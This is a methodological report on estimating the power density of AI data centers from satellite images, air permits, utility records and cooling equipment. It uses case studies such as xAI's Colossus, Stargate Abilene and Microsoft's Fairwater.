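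The study has areas for 403 of its 675 facilities (60%) and lists several possible reasons for the gaps. Address databases don't have a roof or parcel point for every building, and an address may belong to another building on the campus. Images can be out of date, and new data centers may not be on the map yet. The map data dates from March 2024, while the study covers May 2024 to April 2025, so any outlines that volunteers drew later would be missing. Because many of the newest large data centers are AI sites, the method probably works worst for the buildings most relevant to this report.

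The method also uses the area of the outline as the floor area, without multiplying by the number of storeys. This probably has little effect on the overall sample, because Baxtel supplied floor areas for 392 facilities. For a single multi-storey building, it could produce the twofold error described above.

### Choosing the unit

The best unit is one building, if the analyst can assign power to it. An average over a whole campus can hide a dense AI building among ordinary cloud buildings. A single hall is usually too small, because halls share electrical rooms and corridors, and there is no obvious way to divide that shared space among them.

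Sometimes a power figure covers more than one building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 321 MW of IT power for Buildings 1 and 2 together, since the Fairwater design pairs its buildings. The analyst should divide this figure by the pair's combined floor area. Assigning half the power to each building would add an unchecked assumption. If the buildings were equal in size but the true split were 60 to 40, the estimated power per floor area would be 17% too low for one building and 25% too high for the other (own arithmetic).

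The filing for Rome gives a single figure of 422 MW for three buildings, so the density of 2.7 kW/m² (254 W/ft²; calculated here) is an average that can't be assigned to any one of them. At the Atlanta campus, Epoch AI reports two more shells under construction and doesn't know whether Microsoft is the tenant. Its figure of 636 MW covers only the first four buildings, so the floor area of the two additional shells has to be excluded.

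## Establishing the electrical capacity

Satellite images show a building's size but not its power capacity, so the analyst has to find the capacity in records written for other purposes, such as limiting air pollution or planning a grid connection. Each record covers only part of the supply or part of the demand, so an estimate based on it tends to be biased in a particular direction.

| Source | What it measures | Usual error |
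|---|---|---|
| Air permit for backup generators | Power available if the grid fails | Too low if backup covers only part of the load, too high if the list includes spares |
| Air permit for on-site turbines | Generation the regulator allows | Too low if the operator installs more, too high if the turbines only back up the grid |
| Utility or grid-operator record | Power supplied or requested through the grid | Too low if the site generates its own, too high if the figure is a request or forecast |
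| Substation rating | The most the grid connection can carry | Too high if it will serve later buildings, too low if turbines supply the rest |
| Cooling equipment | Heat the site can remove | Either direction |
| Company statement | Often the finished site | Too high before completion, too low if the figure is IT power |
| Electricity bill | Average draw | Too low |

### From a generator list to megawatts

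Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit. The permit or its application usually gives the number of units and the rating of each, which leads to a first estimate:

backup capacity = (number of units − spares) × rating per unit

Operators often size their backup generators to carry the whole site at peak load, in which case the total generator capacity in the permit is close to facility power. However, Epoch AI warns that backup at the largest AI sites increasingly falls well short of peak load. For those sites, the permit total is closer to a lower limit on facility power, unless it also includes generators for later phases.

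The gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, illustrate the calculation. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). An earlier complaint to the department, *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), lists the SMT-130, the largest model then at the site, at 16 MW. If all 15 turbines are of that model, they can generate 240 MW, or 224 MW with one kept in reserve for maintenance and 208 MW with two (own arithmetic).

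The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, describes these turbines as a secondary emergency backup. The site's grid supply was due to reach 300 MW. An analyst who used the turbine permit to estimate the site's capacity would get a figure 20% to 31% below that. Adding the turbines to the grid supply would give up to 540 MW, 80% above the grid supply alone (own arithmetic).

A site's generating capacity depends on the rating of its turbines as much as on their number. Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that xAI has a permit for 41 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. That is about 29 MW per turbine. Applying the 16 MW rating from Memphis would give 656 MW, little more than half the permitted capacity (own arithmetic).

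Finding the permit can be the hardest step, since publication varies by local government. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list of a public data center tracker, includes air permits and generator registers from California and Virginia, and planning and grid records from Ireland. The analyst may also need to search across borders and under other company names. For example, the Southaven turbines are in Mississippi but serve a data center in Tennessee, and the correspondence about them with Mississippi's regulator names a subsidiary, MZX Tech.

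### Colossus 1 and the power outside the grid records

When xAI started Colossus in a former factory in June 2024, the site had little grid power. DataCenter Dynamics reported 8 MW, with an upgrade to 50 MW planned and a new substation to add 150 MW. In January 2025, Fortune reported that xAI was running temporary generators while the utility worked on the first 150 MW.

In May 2025, the utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), reported that the site was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one (MLGW, 2025). A request for another 150 MW was awaiting approval by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies MLGW's electricity. MLGW expected to deliver that power by December 2025, for a total of 300 MW.

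MLGW also stated that it had no role in xAI's turbines because they were "behind the meter", meaning that the site generates the electricity on its own side of the utility's meter. This power never passes through the grid connection, so utility records of deliveries would not include it.

In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site with a combined capacity of 422 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. That was nearly three times the 150 MW that MLGW reported the following month.

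The Federation of American Scientists writes that regulators had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but the Southern Environmental Law Center, which campaigned against the turbines, says xAI had no permit when it installed them. On either account, an analyst who relied on permit records would have counted at most 15 turbines, fewer than half of those on the site.

The photographs did not show how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor claimed that only 15 were. The Southern Environmental Law Center then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 running on April 24, according to its timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The thermal images don't establish the load either, because a turbine can run below its rated output.

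The turbines' combined rating was probably well above what the computers needed. On May 1, xAI's first phase was fully operational on 150 MW of grid power and the temporary turbines were being removed, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). If the grid connection could replace the turbines, the first phase needed about 150 MW, and the turbines' 422 MW rating overstated its demand by a factor of 2.8 (own arithmetic). The Chamber promoted the project, so its account warrants some caution. The account also mentions 150 MW of batteries, but these don't add to the supply because they only store electricity from other sources.

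The ratio depends heavily on which record of electrical capacity is used. The main building at Colossus covers about 73,000 m². With the original 8 MW, its power density would be 0.11 kW/m² (10 W/ft²), far too low for a working data center. It would be 2.1 kW/m² (191 W/ft²) with 150 MW and 4.1 kW/m² (382 W/ft²; own arithmetic) with 300 MW. The 150 MW density is not much higher than the average for large American data centers, even though the building was full of accelerators.

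The same gap appeared at Colossus 2, xAI's next data center in Memphis. In July 2025, MLGW (2025) stated that it supplied about 0.5 MW to the address and no power to the supercomputer. The site later ran on 27 turbines across the state line in Mississippi, which could generate up to 495 MW, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI's Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. By July 2026, regulators' correspondence listed 59 turbines, about twice as many as xAI had acknowledged, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*.

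TVA connected Colossus 2 to the grid in late 2026. Elon Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm the figure. With the 1.2 GW from the permitted turbines, the total supply would be about 2.2 GW. Skidmore puts the data center's capacity at more than 1.2 GW, rising to 1.7 GW with two further buildings. The total supply can therefore exceed the data center's capacity, particularly if the turbines also serve xAI's other data centers nearby.

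### Substations, forecasts and company statements

A substation's rating limits how much power can reach a site through the grid. In 2024, the utility MLGW marked two substations at Colossus on a satellite image, one of 8 MW and a future one of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists later found a third in a newer image. It was similar in size to the 150 MW substation, which was delivering 142 MW, so they inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The estimate matched MLGW's plan for a second 150 MW. This method requires a nearby substation of known rating for comparison.

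At Abilene, a 200 MW substation was ready when the first two buildings opened, and Epoch AI judged it large enough for both. But each building has a facility power capacity of 147 MW, which makes 294 MW for the two (own arithmetic). The substation could probably carry their average draw, but the gas turbines next to the buildings would have to cover part of the peak. Dividing the substation's rating by two would give 100 MW per building, which underestimates the capacity of each by about a third.

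Grid operators also publish requests and forecasts, which may describe power not yet supplied. For Colossus 2, MLGW discussed options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW before xAI made a final request. Such figures give some indication of a developer's plans, but they don't establish a building's capacity.

The figure is more useful once an operator has signed a contract. Operators typically contract for a site's maximum theoretical demand, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). The paper's model uses servers with a maximum draw of 8.5 kW and an average of 7.3 kW. Contracted power is therefore close to facility capacity as this report defines it, provided the site has no generation of its own. A contract may also allow the utility to reduce supply at times. MLGW's agreement, for example, requires xAI to cut its grid use when demand is high, which lowers the average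 draw but not the capacity.

Companies often don't say what their megawatt figures refer to. Musk has claimed more than 1 GW of IT capacity for xAI's data centers around Memphis, but Skidmore notes that it is unclear how much of this is operating and how much is installed without electricity. Khazna describes its 100 MW site in Ajman as 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Because the figure is a sum over halls, it is more likely to be IT power than facility power. If so, a peak PUE of 1.4 would put facility power at 140 MW (own arithmetic).

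### Cooling equipment as a cross-check

A site can't run more computers than it can cool, so the cooling units visible from above give Epoch AI an estimate of capacity that doesn't depend on the operator or the utility. Its researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and modeled how much heat a unit can remove from features such as its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

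IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. Total cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power, unless the operator has installed spare units.

A cooling unit's real capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice the model's prediction, because it depends on operating conditions such as temperature. But in practice, when Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

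These results probably somewhat overstate the model's accuracy at an unfamiliar site, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. A factor of 1.4 is also large compared with the difference the analyst wants to detect. For a building at 147 MW, it gives a range of 105 to 206 MW, almost a twofold spread, and AI buildings may be only about twice as dense as the average large data center (own arithmetic). A cooling estimate alone may therefore not be precise enough to distinguish an AI building from an average large data center.

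The closest match comes from Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A draft air permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. Three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, an industry unit equal to 4.396 kW of heat. The permit therefore implies:

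144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW = 211.7 MW of cooling

The two results differ by 0.6% (own arithmetic). This match confirms the size of the towers, but not the power of the computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 79 MW of IT power per building, so the towers could remove about 2.7 times as much heat as the computers produce. Spare towers and a design for very hot days might explain part of this difference. Equating cooling capacity with facility power would give 210.5 MW, whereas 79 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 give about 95 MW (own arithmetic).

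The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations give a range of about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, compared with an expected capacity of 300 MW. The range is too wide to determine the building's power density, but it rules out the 8 MW in the first grid record and suggests that 150 MW is too low for the finished site. The model can't be used for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

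### The Fairwater error

The model also depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. When Epoch AI's researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its cooling units for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They recognized this as unrealistic for a building of its size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 MW of IT power for the first building. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 443 MW of facility power, less than a third of the original estimate (own arithmetic).

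The mistake is understandable because the fans look similar in size from above. Fairwater has 172 fans, each twenty feet (6.1 m) across, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*, and those on the Omaha towers are nearly as large. The Omaha towers can remove about 15 MW of heat per fan because some of their water evaporates, which carries away a great deal of heat. Fairwater's water stays in a sealed loop, and the fans only blow air over the loop. If all 172 fans serve the first building at Fairwater, each has to remove only 2 to 3 MW (own arithmetic).

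Calculating megawatts per floor area would have revealed the error. Tom's Hardware reports 111,000 m² for the buildings at the site, which gives 13.5 kW/m² (1,255 W/ft²) at 1.5 GW and 4.0 kW/m² (371 W/ft²) at the corrected 443 MW (own arithmetic). The higher figure is about four times the density at Abilene, a large enough difference that an analyst should recheck the equipment.

This check becomes circular if the analyst discards every power estimate that gives an unusual density, because the remaining buildings will then all appear to have normal densities. An implausible ratio is a good reason to look for a mistake in the inputs, as Epoch AI's researchers did, but the corrected capacity should come from new evidence about the equipment.

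Agreement between two sources can also mislead. The cooling estimate was wrong about the equipment, but it was within 2% of the 1,480 MW that MISO, the regional grid operator, planned for Microsoft's load in the area in 2026. An analyst could easily have taken the two figures as confirmation of each other.

### Reconciling the Abilene estimates

Epoch AI made six estimates of the electrical capacity of an Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, based partly on reports of power capacity and partly on its own models of cooling equipment and chips. It considered 147 MW the most trustworthy and consistent value, well below the range's midpoint of about 165 MW.

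Public figures for the site support a value near the lower end. The calculations below are this report's own, not Epoch AI's six estimates.

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's plan for the campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Oracle's figure for six buildings | 618 MW ÷ 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
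| 50,000 GPUs in 130 kW racks of 72 | 90.3 MW × 1.14 × 1.4 | 144 MW |

The last row starts from the number of chips and includes Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but the number of chips is seldom public. The last two rows also depend on an assumed peak PUE of 1.4. With a PUE of 1.2, they would fall to about 124 MW and 123 MW.

An estimate of 190 MW per building is harder to fit with the other evidence. Eight such buildings would need 1,520 MW, 320 MW more than the two substations can supply (own arithmetic). The ten gas turbines on the site might cover the shortfall, so the substations don't rule out the estimate. But 190 MW is 1.29 times the chosen value, so if it came from counting cooling units, the difference would be within the model's normal error.

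The four rows agree partly because they share an origin. Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe reported earlier, so Oracle may have repeated the design figure. The GPU count also comes from Crusoe, and the substations presumably follow the same campus plan. Estimates from cooling equipment are less precise, but they are valuable because they don't depend on the companies' figures.

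### IT power, facility power and average draw

Before dividing by floor area, the analyst has to convert every figure to the same basis. Using the 103 MW of IT power for an Abilene building instead of its 147 MW of facility power would make the building look 30% less dense than it is (own arithmetic).

Average draw is facility power times the load factor, the share of a site's capacity that it uses on average. Guidi and colleagues take their load factors mainly from modeling by Newkirk and colleagues. In that modeling, the load factor is about 0.48 for conventional sites and 0.62 for AI training if engineers size a site by its servers' total rated power. If they size it by the highest power measured in operation, they build less capacity for the same servers, and the factors rise to 0.58 and 0.75.

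Load factors are well below 1 because engineers size the electrical supply for the hottest weather and add a margin for safety and growth. Servers run closer to their limits. One estimate is that servers at large cloud companies run at full power 48.8% of the time and at 34.2% of full power the rest of the time, an average load factor of 0.66. Guidi and colleagues warn that applying such a server-level factor to the whole site's capacity overstates the site's average draw by 9 to 18 percentage points.

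| | Conventional site | AI training site |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.48–0.58 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Average draw of a site with 100 MW capacity | 48–58 MW | 62–75 MW |
| Error if draw is read as capacity | 42–52% too low | 25–38% too low |
| Capacity of a site that draws 50 MW on average | 86–104 MW | 67–81 MW |

The last two rows are this report's own arithmetic. An Abilene building would draw about 91 to 110 MW on average. Treating that as its capacity would reduce its calculated power density from 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) to between 2.0 and 2.4 kW/m² (188 to 227 W/ft²), much closer to the average of 1.6 kW/m² (149 W/ft²) for large American data centers. Comparing average draw at both kinds of building would avoid this problem and might widen the gap in power density, since AI training sites use more of their capacity.

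Some studies instead define the load factor as average draw divided by the site's own highest draw. By this definition, the synthetic load profiles in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) have load factors of 98.7% for AI training and 92.3% for inference (answering users' queries). *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the demand of a fleet of 155,410 GPUs and finds an average of about 56 MW and a load factor of 82%. This load factor is lower partly because demand grew by 39% over the six months of data, so the early weeks pulled the average further below the peak.

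These values can't replace those in the table, because a site may never reach its full capacity. In a simulation of a 10 MW data center, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that power peaked at about 7.3 MW even with every server in use. If a training site peaked at the same share of its capacity and averaged 98.7% of that peak, its average draw would be about 72% of capacity, within the range for AI training above (own arithmetic).

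Electricity bills must first be converted to average power using a price per kilowatt-hour. *From partial records to massive bills* (The Daily Memphian, 2026) reports that xAI's Memphis bills averaged $4.5 million a month in 2025. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that pays for an average draw of about 103 MW; at 5 or 7 cents, the result would be 123 or 88 MW (own arithmetic). The bills exclude electricity from the turbines and include months before xAI appears to have fully connected to its new substation in April. The result is therefore well below the 150 MW that the utility was supplying by May and the 300 MW planned for the site.

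Converting a metered draw back into capacity requires a load factor, which depends on whether the site trains AI, and that is partly what the analyst is trying to find out. If a building with unknown contents draws 50 MW on average, its capacity could be anywhere from 67 to 104 MW. Assuming the AI load factor would give the lower capacity and make the building look less dense than assuming the conventional one. The analyst should therefore keep the whole range unless a permit, a grid contract or the cooling equipment narrows it.

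## Matching power and floor area during construction

A correct capacity figure and a correct floor area can still give a badly wrong density if they describe the site at different dates. The risk is greatest during construction. A permit describes the final plan, while a satellite image shows the roofs standing on the day it was taken. The utility often supplies power in steps, and most of the racks arrive last.

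The table uses a campus modeled on Stargate Abilene, with eight identical buildings of 45,000 m² and 147 MW each. All densities are this report's own calculations.

| Power counted | Floor counted | Calculation | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight planned buildings | Two finished buildings | 1,176 MW ÷ 90,000 m² | 13.1 kW/m² (1,214 W/ft²) |
| Two energized buildings | Eight finished roofs | 294 MW ÷ 360,000 m² | 0.8 kW/m² (76 W/ft²) |
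| Two energized buildings | The same two buildings | 294 MW ÷ 90,000 m² | 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) |
| Eight planned buildings | The same eight buildings | 1,176 MW ÷ 360,000 m² | 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) |

Dividing planned power by current floor area makes the density four times too high, and dividing current power by planned floor area makes it four times too low. The low result is probably more dangerous because it is less likely to be rechecked. It is 0.8 kW/m², half the average for large American data centers, which looks unremarkable. The high result is 13 kW/m², close to the implausible value that the cooling mistake at Fairwater would have given, so a careful analyst would recheck it.

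Dividing planned power by planned floor area also gives 3.3 kW/m², even before any building has a roof. But this figure describes what the developer intends to build, so the analyst should label it a design density.

The real Abilene campus went through a similar phase. In late July 2026, all eight buildings had roofs, but Epoch AI counted only four as operational. Dividing the power of those four by the area of all eight gives 1.6 kW/m² (152 W/ft²; own arithmetic), the same as the average for large American data centers. Anyone relying on that figure would have mistaken one of the world's largest AI campuses for ordinary cloud buildings.

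### What each construction stage shows

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages an analyst can follow in satellite images, ending with commissioning (testing equipment before a building enters service). The table adds what each stage suggests about power and chips.

| Stage | Visible from above | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare earth, new roads | Only what the plans state | Nothing |
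| Foundations | Outline of the slab | None for computing yet | Sometimes the planned rows of racks |
| Steel | Frame, possibly upper floors | None for computing yet | Nothing new |
| Roof | Final footprint | Unknown, usually none | Probably none |
| Cladding | Closed walls | Unknown | Racks could arrive unseen |
| Cooling and substation | Chillers, fans, transformers | Rough upper limit on what the building can run | Capacity to run chips, but not their presence |
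| Commissioning | Less construction traffic, some equipment still lying around | Probably energized, at least in part | Possibly the first racks |

An image of the foundations is worth keeping because the roof soon hides them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the slab may show how many rows of racks the builder plans. This gives at most an upper limit on the number of racks, since a hall may have room for far more racks than its power supply can run.

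The roof is easier to date than the cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, free, low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, but sharp images are sporadic. An analyst may therefore know within a week when a roof closed, but only within several months when the chillers arrived.

Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and allows more time if cooling or power equipment is missing. The 150 days would have been too short for Building 4 at Abilene, which had its roof by September 26, 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it was operational by May 23, 2026, at least 239 days later (own arithmetic). The two intervals may not end at the same event, since the 150 days run to the first sign of live load and the Abilene estimate counts the building's full capacity.

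A building can also look finished long before it enters service. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the first building's cooling and backup generators looked complete from above in September 2025, but Epoch AI dates the start of its operation to April 16, 2026, based on a Microsoft post. Two months later, Microsoft announced that the site was "fully operational", according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). Some companies use "operational" to mean that the site draws power, and others to mean that the first computing cluster is online.

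A hall under construction can already contain accelerators, although probably not its full number. OpenAI said that Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, while the interior work on Building 1 was not due to finish until September.

### Ajman: announcements ahead of the building

On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared these statements with dated satellite images. An image from the day before the announcement supported the first claim, showing the site's outline and freshly disturbed earth.

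On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end. On August 22, four months after the announcement, the steel was only nearing completion and part of the eastern foundation was still exposed. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an analyst who took the phrase literally would have placed the building at least one stage too far along.

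The error in the opening date was larger. In mid-November 2025, after the promised quarter had ended, the builders were still working on the roof. Khazna had by then postponed completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026, about 26 months after the first announcement (own calculation). That is within the 18 to 30 months the Federation of American Scientists gives as usual for a data center. An analyst who recorded the announced 100 MW as working capacity in late 2025 would have counted power that the building could not yet use.

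Analysts disagree about how common such delays are. Sims, in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, cites the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that 30% to 50% of the AI data centers planned for the United States in 2026 will be late or canceled. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW for that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes such claims. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones.

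Both estimates could be partly right, because a forecast that already discounts company announcements doesn't have to change when a company misses its date. Neither is of much help in assessing a particular building, for which a dated image is better evidence.

### Plans that change

In January 2025, Microsoft paused early work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin. A spokesperson said the company was evaluating the project's scope and "recent changes in technology" that might affect the design, according to ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center*. The public broadcaster WPR reported that the pause covered sites of 115 and 791 acres, while work continued on the 215-acre first phase. Microsoft later restarted preliminary work on the land for future phases, and WPR then reported a second pause.

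Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, when the fourth building was to open. By May 2026, satellite images showed that Microsoft had changed the design, replacing the original grading in one area with grading for nine buildings. Epoch AI now projects eleven buildings with 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

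The average per building fell from 825 MW to about 247 MW (own arithmetic), although some of the drop may reflect better power estimates rather than smaller buildings. Dividing the old projection by the 111,000 m² reported for the site's buildings would give about 30 kW/m² (2,760 W/ft²; own arithmetic). That is higher than the 20.8 kW/m² (1,932 W/ft²) predicted for a building packed tightly with AI racks.

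Building approvals are an even less direct indicator of what stands on the site. Microsoft received approval for 15 additional buildings in early 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). In May, one building was operational and the shell of a second was almost complete.

Permitted capacity can match the capacity on site even when the equipment is different. xAI's 1.2 GW permit for Colossus 2, from March 2026, covers only permanent generators. The energy data company Cleanview reports that xAI had installed none of them by mid-May, when satellite images showed an estimated 59 temporary turbines with about 1.3 GW. The similar totals could wrongly suggest that xAI had installed the permitted generators. Adding the two would give 2.5 GW, almost twice the capacity on site (own arithmetic).

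Sometimes a site's purpose also changes. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. GlobeSt reports that Epoch AI expected its power to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. Dividing the later power by the earlier floor area alone would overstate the density, while averaging over the finished campus could mix two generations of buildings.

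### Shells without power

GovTech reports that Digital Realty's SJC37, a four-storey building in Santa Clara, California, had a complete exterior but contained no equipment. The developer applied to build it in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). The local utility does not expect to finish the necessary upgrade until 2028. A nearby building owned by Stack Infrastructure has four floors of empty data halls, according to The Real Deal (2025), and the company did not expect power until 2027.

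Tom's Hardware's *Silicon Valley data centers totalling nearly 100MW could 'sit empty for years'* gives SJC37 an area of 430,000 ft² (about 39,900 m²) and a planned capacity of 48 MW. Its design density is 1.2 kW/m² (112 W/ft²; own arithmetic), which is ordinary for a data center, but its present density is zero because it has no power supply. The problem persisted into June 2026, when the Los Angeles Times' *The other anti-data center movement* reported that some new data centers in Silicon Valley were empty because of long waits for a grid connection.

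A developer may accept this risk because the shell costs less than the rest of the project. Digital Realty typically spends about 20% to 25% of the final construction cost on the shell, according to The Real Deal. A finished shell therefore represents a serious investment, but most of the spending may still be to come.

The clearest case from 2026 is an AI campus that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin. TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* reports that two of the four planned buildings were enclosed in September and that equipment was being installed in parts of them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, apparently based on an earlier image, describes the same two buildings as roughly half roofed and lists the site's IT power as 0 MW.

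The transmission line for the campus did not have approval. Urban Milwaukee reported in August that state regulators had voted unanimously to revoke their finding that the application was complete, after the transmission company ATC filed or refiled 564 documents. ATC filed a revised application in September, according to Kiefer (2026), *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*.

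The site's total demand is 1.3 GW according to utility records, and its IT power is 902 MW according to Vantage, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.44 (own arithmetic). Vantage had asked about an initial supply of roughly 310 MW in 2027, but a longer review could delay partial service until June 2028 and the full 1.3 GW until April 2029. If all four buildings are finished when the first 310 MW arrive, dividing that supply by their combined floor area would give less than a quarter of the design density. Dividing 1.3 GW by the floor area of the two buildings enclosed today would give twice the design density, assuming all four are the same size (own arithmetic).

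Some announced data centers don't have a building yet. The British company Nscale announced a 90 MW AI data center in Loughton, Essex, for 2027. The site was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026, and the network operator has said it can't supply enough power until the early 2030s, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*.

### Power without chips

A hall can also have power before it has accelerators. In 2025, SemiAnalysis noted that a data center's GPUs become operational some time after the data center does. It expected Colossus 2 to have capacity ready for GPUs that xAI still had to raise the money to buy.

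Abilene may have had such a gap in 2026. On March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 and the on-site gas power plant looked complete. But on April 22, Oracle reported that only 200 MW was operational, which matches the IT power of the first two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 became operational about a month later. Until then, they could have been waiting for power, chips or the end of testing, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

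Even a correct figure for megawatts per floor area doesn't show that accelerators have been installed, because a hall can be energized while empty. An Abilene building has the same density whether it holds 50,000 GPUs or none, so the date the chips arrived needs separate evidence.

### A dated table

The safest way to avoid these errors is a table with one row per building and a date for every entry. The example shows the Abilene campus as of July 28, 2026, using Epoch AI's observations and estimates. "By" gives the date of the first evidence, but the event may have happened earlier. The densities are this report's own calculations.

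| Building | Roof | Cooling | Energized | Known occupancy | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By June 2025 | In place by June 2025 | By September 2025 | In full operation | 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) |
| 2 | By January 2026 | Complete by January 2026 | By December 2025 | In full operation | 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) |
| 3 | By January 2026 | Complete by January 2026 | Probably by May 2026 | Estimated, not confirmed | 0–3.3 kW/m² (0–303 W/ft²) |
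| 4 | By September 2025 | Complete by March 2026 | Probably by May 2026 | Estimated, not confirmed | 0–3.3 kW/m² (0–303 W/ft²) |
| 5 | By July 2026 | Little or none in January 2026 | Not confirmed | None | 0–3.3 kW/m² (0–303 W/ft²) |
| 6 | By July 2026 | None in March 2026 | Not confirmed | None | 0–3.3 kW/m² (0–303 W/ft²) |
| 7 | By July 2026 | Little or none in January 2026 | Not confirmed | None | 0–3.3 kW/m² (0–303 W/ft²) |
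| 8 | By July 2026 | Little or none in January 2026 | Not confirmed | None | 0–3.3 kW/m² (0–303 W/ft²) |

The analyst calculates a single density only for buildings whose power and floor area figures are for the same date, and gives a range for the others. Only two buildings here qualify, but they are enough to show that the campus has about twice the power density of the average large American data center. An average over all eight roofs could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.3 kW/m² (76 to 303 W/ft²), which is too wide a range to show much.

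Partial evidence can narrow the range of possible loads. In January 2026, Building 4 had about 80% of its chillers. If the maximum load is proportional to the number of chillers, the building could have run at no more than about 118 MW, or 2.6 kW/m² (243 W/ft²; own arithmetic).

New evidence should change only the rows it concerns. On September 10, 2026, Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. If "delivered" means that the chips are installed and ready, as Epoch AI assumes, this settles the status of Buildings 3 to 6. Epoch AI counts Buildings 7 and 8 as operational from November 1, but it estimated that date from how long Building 3 took to progress from a similar stage. The densities of Buildings 7 and 8 should remain ranges until someone observes the buildings running.

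### Evidence that a hall is running

Cooling equipment can sit idle after installation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that in September 2025 the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but its turbines were not fully connected. By January 2026, another array of large fans was almost complete, but Epoch AI did not raise its estimate of operating IT power until April.

Thermal images come closer to showing whether a hall is operating, because they record heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones to take them. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists see potential in satellites too, since walls, chillers and substations may all give off detectable heat. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m, at which an Abilene building would be about 60 pixels wide (own arithmetic).

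A warm building may contain no accelerators. Ordinary servers also give off heat, and engineers test new halls with load banks, which are electric heaters that stand in for servers. Several images taken over a few months would help distinguish a short test from regular operation.

Utility notices can show when grid power arrives, as MLGW's did for the successive steps at Colossus. They are less informative about a site with its own generation. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Crusoe is serving the first 1.2 GW at Abilene with grid electricity and a 300 MW gas plant while it waits for more grid capacity. The lack of a full grid connection therefore doesn't prove that a hall is idle.

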